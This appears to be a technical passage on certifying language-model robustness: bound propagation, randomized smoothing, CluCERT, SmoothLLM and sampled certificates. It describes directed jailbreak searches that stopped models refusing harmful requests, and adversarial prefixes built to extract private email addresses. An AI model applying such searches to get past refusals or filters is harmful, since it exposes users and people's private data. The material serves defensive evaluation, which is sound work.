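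Bound propagation is faster. The verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates, for every later number in the network, a range that is certain to contain the true value. These ranges can be too wide. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and that the network computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and then $z = y_1 + y_2$. Since $z = 2x_1$, it lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that handles each layer separately calculates that $y_1$ and $y_2$ lie between −2 and 2, which gives a range of −4 to 4 for $z$. If the answer changes only when $z$ exceeds 3, the answer is safe, but this verifier cannot prove it.

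Tighter methods track how each number depends on the original inputs, which gives the exact range here. If the result is still inconclusive, the verifier can split the input region into smaller pieces and check each one. Bound propagation never proves a false property, but without this splitting it can fail to prove a true one.

The excess width of the bounds can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for some of the intermediate numbers to save memory. In networks with 256 units per layer, this shifted the final bounds by almost nothing with two layers, by up to 6 with four layers and by up to 790 with six. Memory is also a problem. Verifying a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights took up about 4 GB, needed nearly 27 GB on a single GPU.

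Language models add further difficulties because they are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out, and then applies the softmax function, which makes each token's weight depend on all the others. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, developed a tighter way to bound softmax and tested it on attention models that are tiny compared with GPT-5.4 and read images of handwritten digits in 16 patches. When the models only had to tell 0 from 1, the tighter bound let the verifier certify 78% of correctly read images against small pixel changes, up from 20%. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

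A verifier also needs a formal definition of $S$. For images, "every pixel changes by at most a set amount" is enough. For text, a tester can list permitted synonyms, but no program can list every rewording that keeps the meaning, and human annotators often disagree about which rewordings do. A sampled certificate needs only a program that draws variants. Wadhwa and colleagues note that existing verifiers also assume that an input has one fixed output, whereas a language model's output is random.

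### Repeated and directed attempts

A low failure rate gives little protection against someone who can try many times. With an inconsistency rate of $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $m$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^m$:

| Rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
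| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a tester sees no failures in $n$ variants, the certificate allows a failure rate as high as $u$, where $(1-u)^n = 5\%$. At that rate, anyone who tries another $n$ variants has a 95% chance of finding a failure. The certificate therefore offers almost no assurance against someone who can make as many queries as the tester did.

A directed search can find a variant that changes the answer in far fewer attempts than random guessing. Suppose each variant fills three slots with one of ten words, and only one of the 1,000 combinations changes the answer to Napoli. The rate of changed answers is 0.1%, so random guessing takes 1,000 attempts on average. But if each correct word raises the probability of Napoli, someone who can see the probabilities can find the right words one slot at a time, which takes at most 28 attempts.

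Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested four deterministic defences on three open models with 50 harmful requests, using a directed search that had full access to the model and the defence. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence, the model no longer refused any of the requests, and in the other it refused 2%.

With three randomised defences, the models still refused 62% to 88% of the requests. Chen and colleagues are cautious about these figures, because randomness can make failures harder to find without removing them. The true worst case lies between the failures that attacks have found and the bound that a proof guarantees.

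### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing seems to be both a sampled certificate and a worst-case proof. It draws random samples and uses binomial bounds, yet it guarantees that no change within a certain distance alters the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard version for image classifiers, which builds a new classifier around an existing one. To label an image, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common label.

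The guarantee relies on the fact that a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and $p$ the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label. If an attacker changes the image by a distance $r$, Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability is still at least

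$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The label keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which is the case whenever $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $p = 99\%$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is about 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or 100 of them by about a tenth of the full range.

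Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and computes a binomial lower bound on $p$ with 99.9% confidence.

The program samples noise rather than attacks, and the 0.1% chance of error is the chance that it overestimates $p$. If the bound on $p$ is correct, the radius covers every change up to that distance, including any an attacker chooses. A consistency certificate, by contrast, permits failures even when its bound is correct.

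This stronger guarantee applies only to the new classifier, which votes over noisy copies. The original can still fail on a slightly altered image, so a developer who certifies the vote but deploys the original has no guarantee. Voting also takes many queries per answer. In an ImageNet test with 100 copies per image, the new classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause such abstentions with changes smaller than the radius.

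Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and for 49% the label was both correct and certified to a radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best figures were 44% and 12%. Sampling limits the radius too. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$.

### Smoothing applied to language models

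For text, the noise is random word or character changes, and the radius is measured in edits. Chen and colleagues smoothed a GPT-4o detector of harmful prompts by randomly replacing tokens, and certified it against an average of 2.02 token changes. This is a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed detector, but paraphrasing a sentence usually changes far more than two tokens.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, with word substitutions as the permitted edits:

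1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps only the most important ones.
2. The program retains a random selection of these words and replaces the rest with synonyms. It produces 1,000 versions in this way.
3. It groups the versions by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 answers each remaining version, and the most common answer wins.
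5. Clopper-Pearson bounds on the share of each answer determine how many word substitutions the vote can withstand.

To see how the last step works, suppose that the shortened text has $n$ words, that the program retains $s$ of them at random, and that an attacker has changed $d$ words. The probability that the retained words include at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

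The argument is that in all other cases, the original and altered texts lead to the same version and so to the same answer. The winning answer's share can therefore fall by at most $\Delta$. With two possible answers, it still wins if its share was above $0.5 + \Delta$.

If the program retains 2 of 20 words and the model always gives the same answer, the vote can withstand five substitutions, because $\Delta$ is 45% for five and 52% for six. If it retains 12 of 20 words, $\Delta$ is already 60% for a single substitution, so this argument cannot certify anything. Retaining fewer words increases the radius but gives the model less of the original text.

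CluCERT's average radii were 1.58 words for film review sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for GSM8K arithmetic problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for an earlier method that masks words. However, these radii depend on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

The formula multiplies $\Delta$ by $\gamma$, the worst-case probability that the answer changes when the retained words include a changed one. The preprint *CluCERT* (2025) replaces $\gamma$ with the winning answer's share, assuming that the answer is roughly independent of whether the program retains the attacked words. An attacker would choose words for which this assumption fails, such as the one adjective that makes a review positive. If the winning share is 70% and the program retains 2 of 20 words, the approximation gives a radius of three substitutions, while the worst case gives only two.

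The proof also assumes that the replacement for a hidden word depends only on the retained words. But CluCERT takes its synonyms from a dictionary database and similar sources, apparently by looking up the hidden word. If an attacker changed that word, the lookup could return different synonyms, and the two texts would no longer lead to the same version. Whether a version survives the grouping step also depends on the other versions, so the counts do not come from independent draws, as Clopper-Pearson requires. The published radii are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

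SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks in a similar way. It makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and returns a response that matches the majority verdict on whether the jailbreak worked. Its original certificate assumed that a jailbreak text stops working completely once at least $k$ of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed but did not reach zero. They therefore assume only that the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes.

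In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example for Llama 2, the jailbreak's fitted success rate after $k$ character changes is $0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$, which falls below 5% at $k = 6$. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the jailbreak, and the defence changes 24 at random. The probability that at least six of these changes fall within the jailbreak is 97.8%, so each copy is safe with probability at least $0.95 \times 0.978 \approx 93\%$. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies to reach a 95% chance that the vote stops the attack. By their formula, three copies would give 98.6% and ten would give over 99.99%.

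Those high percentages require $\varepsilon$ to be at most 5% for each jailbreak, but the fitted curve is an average over the jailbreaks in the test. If one in 20 jailbreaks always survived the changes and the rest never did, the average would also be 5%, and no number of copies could raise the defence's success rate above 95%. The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted curve may not carry over to other attacks and models. Although the certificate derives from smoothing, it is closer to a statement about a particular population of attacks than to a worst-case proof.

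### Combining a verifier with sampling

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to draw prompts and run the verifier BEAVER on each one. BEAVER accounts for the randomness in the model's response to a given prompt, while sampling accounts for the randomness in which prompt is drawn.

One experiment tested for leaks of private email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. For each of ten base prompts, the program drew 50 random prefixes designed to make the model disclose the address. BEAVER returned a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a safe response to each prefixed prompt. The program averaged the lower and upper limits separately over the 50 prefixes, then widened the resulting range at both ends by an empirical Bernstein margin for sampling error, splitting the permitted 5% error between the two ends.

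For Qwen3 4B, the ranges for the probability of a safe response averaged 52% to 76%, so the model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average range was 39% to 90%, so the chance was at least 10%.

The 24% comes entirely from three of the ten base prompts. For these, the upper limit on the probability of a safe response was 20.9%, and for the other seven it was 100%. The 20.9% is exactly the Bernstein margin for 50 draws that are all zero:

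$$\frac{7\ln(2/0.025)}{3 \times 49} \approx 0.209.$$

BEAVER must therefore have found almost no chance of a safe response under any of the 50 prefixes. For most of the other seven, the lower limit was close to 79%, the highest possible with 50 draws, so the model hardly ever leaked. The true average is probably about 30%, and the certified figure is lower only because the sample is small. The upper limits for Qwen3 were the same without the adversarial prefixes, so the prefixes do not explain the certified leaks.

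The result is hard to reconcile with a second test, in which Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one response per prompt at the model's default settings and got a range of 94% to 99% for safe behaviour. They attribute the gap to decoding, since BEAVER covers all possible responses. Decoding cannot fully explain it, because default settings still choose among responses to which the model assigns some probability, and on three of the ten base prompts almost none of these were safe. The two tests probably also differed in their prompts or in what they counted as a leak. Until somebody explains the gap, the 24% is weak evidence about how often users would see leaks.

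Wadhwa and colleagues combine the methods differently, by drawing a random sample of 300 prompts and counting those that BEAVER proves risky (a violation rate above 10%). They count undecided prompts as not risky, so the lower bound on the share of risky prompts stays valid. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their own email test were risky for each of five open models.

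A consistency certificate needs an upper bound on the inconsistency rate, so undecided variants must count as failures. Suppose BEAVER proves for each of 59 random variants that the chance of an answer other than Liverpool is at most 10%. The tester can then state, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of variants exceed that 10% limit. The overall inconsistency rate could still be as high as $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 14.5\%$. One consistent answer to each of 59 variants would limit the overall rate to 5% with far less computation. The combined method is worthwhile when the tester wants to know how many variants are unreliable rather than how often answers change on average.

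The certificate doesn't protect against an attacker who picks the prompt, because it is based on a random sample of prompts. It also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most closed models.

### Choosing a guarantee

Chaudhary and colleagues make the strongest case for sampling. Verifiers that analyse a network's internals do not scale to modern language models, lose precision as networks grow, and need weights that companies keep secret. There are so many possible inputs that some almost certainly cause failures, so trying to prove perfect behaviour would often mean trying to prove something false. They conclude that black-box statistical certification "provides the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments".

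For a closed model and a large set of variants, a sampled certificate is usually the only option. The answers to some variants imply nothing certain about the others unless the tester makes assumptions about the model, and the binomial bound needs no such assumptions. Worst-case guarantees are still possible for closed models in some cases. If the set of variants is small, the tester can check every one. Smoothing also needs only the model's answers and covers every edit within its radius, if the developer is willing to deploy the voting system and pay for the extra queries.

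The opposing argument is that attackers do not draw from the tester's distribution. They look for one failure and can use it repeatedly. A failure rate of one in a billion under $D$ could come from a single phrase that works for everyone once it is published. Chen and colleagues emphasise that worst-case robustness holds against every attack within the stated limits, including attacks not yet invented. Where somebody gains from a failure, a low average failure rate is therefore not an adequate safety case. However, proofs do not cover attacks outside their stated limits, and an attacker who can rewrite a whole sentence is not restricted to the two substitutions that a smoothed model can withstand.

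A sampled certificate suits a chatbot whose customers are not trying to make it fail. If the variants resemble what customers write, a 0.1% rate of changed answers means about 1,000 per million questions, and the company can decide whether that is acceptable. A sampled certificate also suits a buyer who compares closed models or checks an update.

If a bank lets customers choose from 500 approved wordings, it should test all 500. For small networks with numerical inputs, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, a formal verifier can sometimes prove or disprove a property for every allowed input. If people will try to evade a filter, its developer should seek a worst-case guarantee for the edits they can define and run directed searches for failures outside that set. Finding one variant that changes the answer disproves the claim that none does, but it is compatible with a certificate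 that allows the answer to change for 1% of variants.
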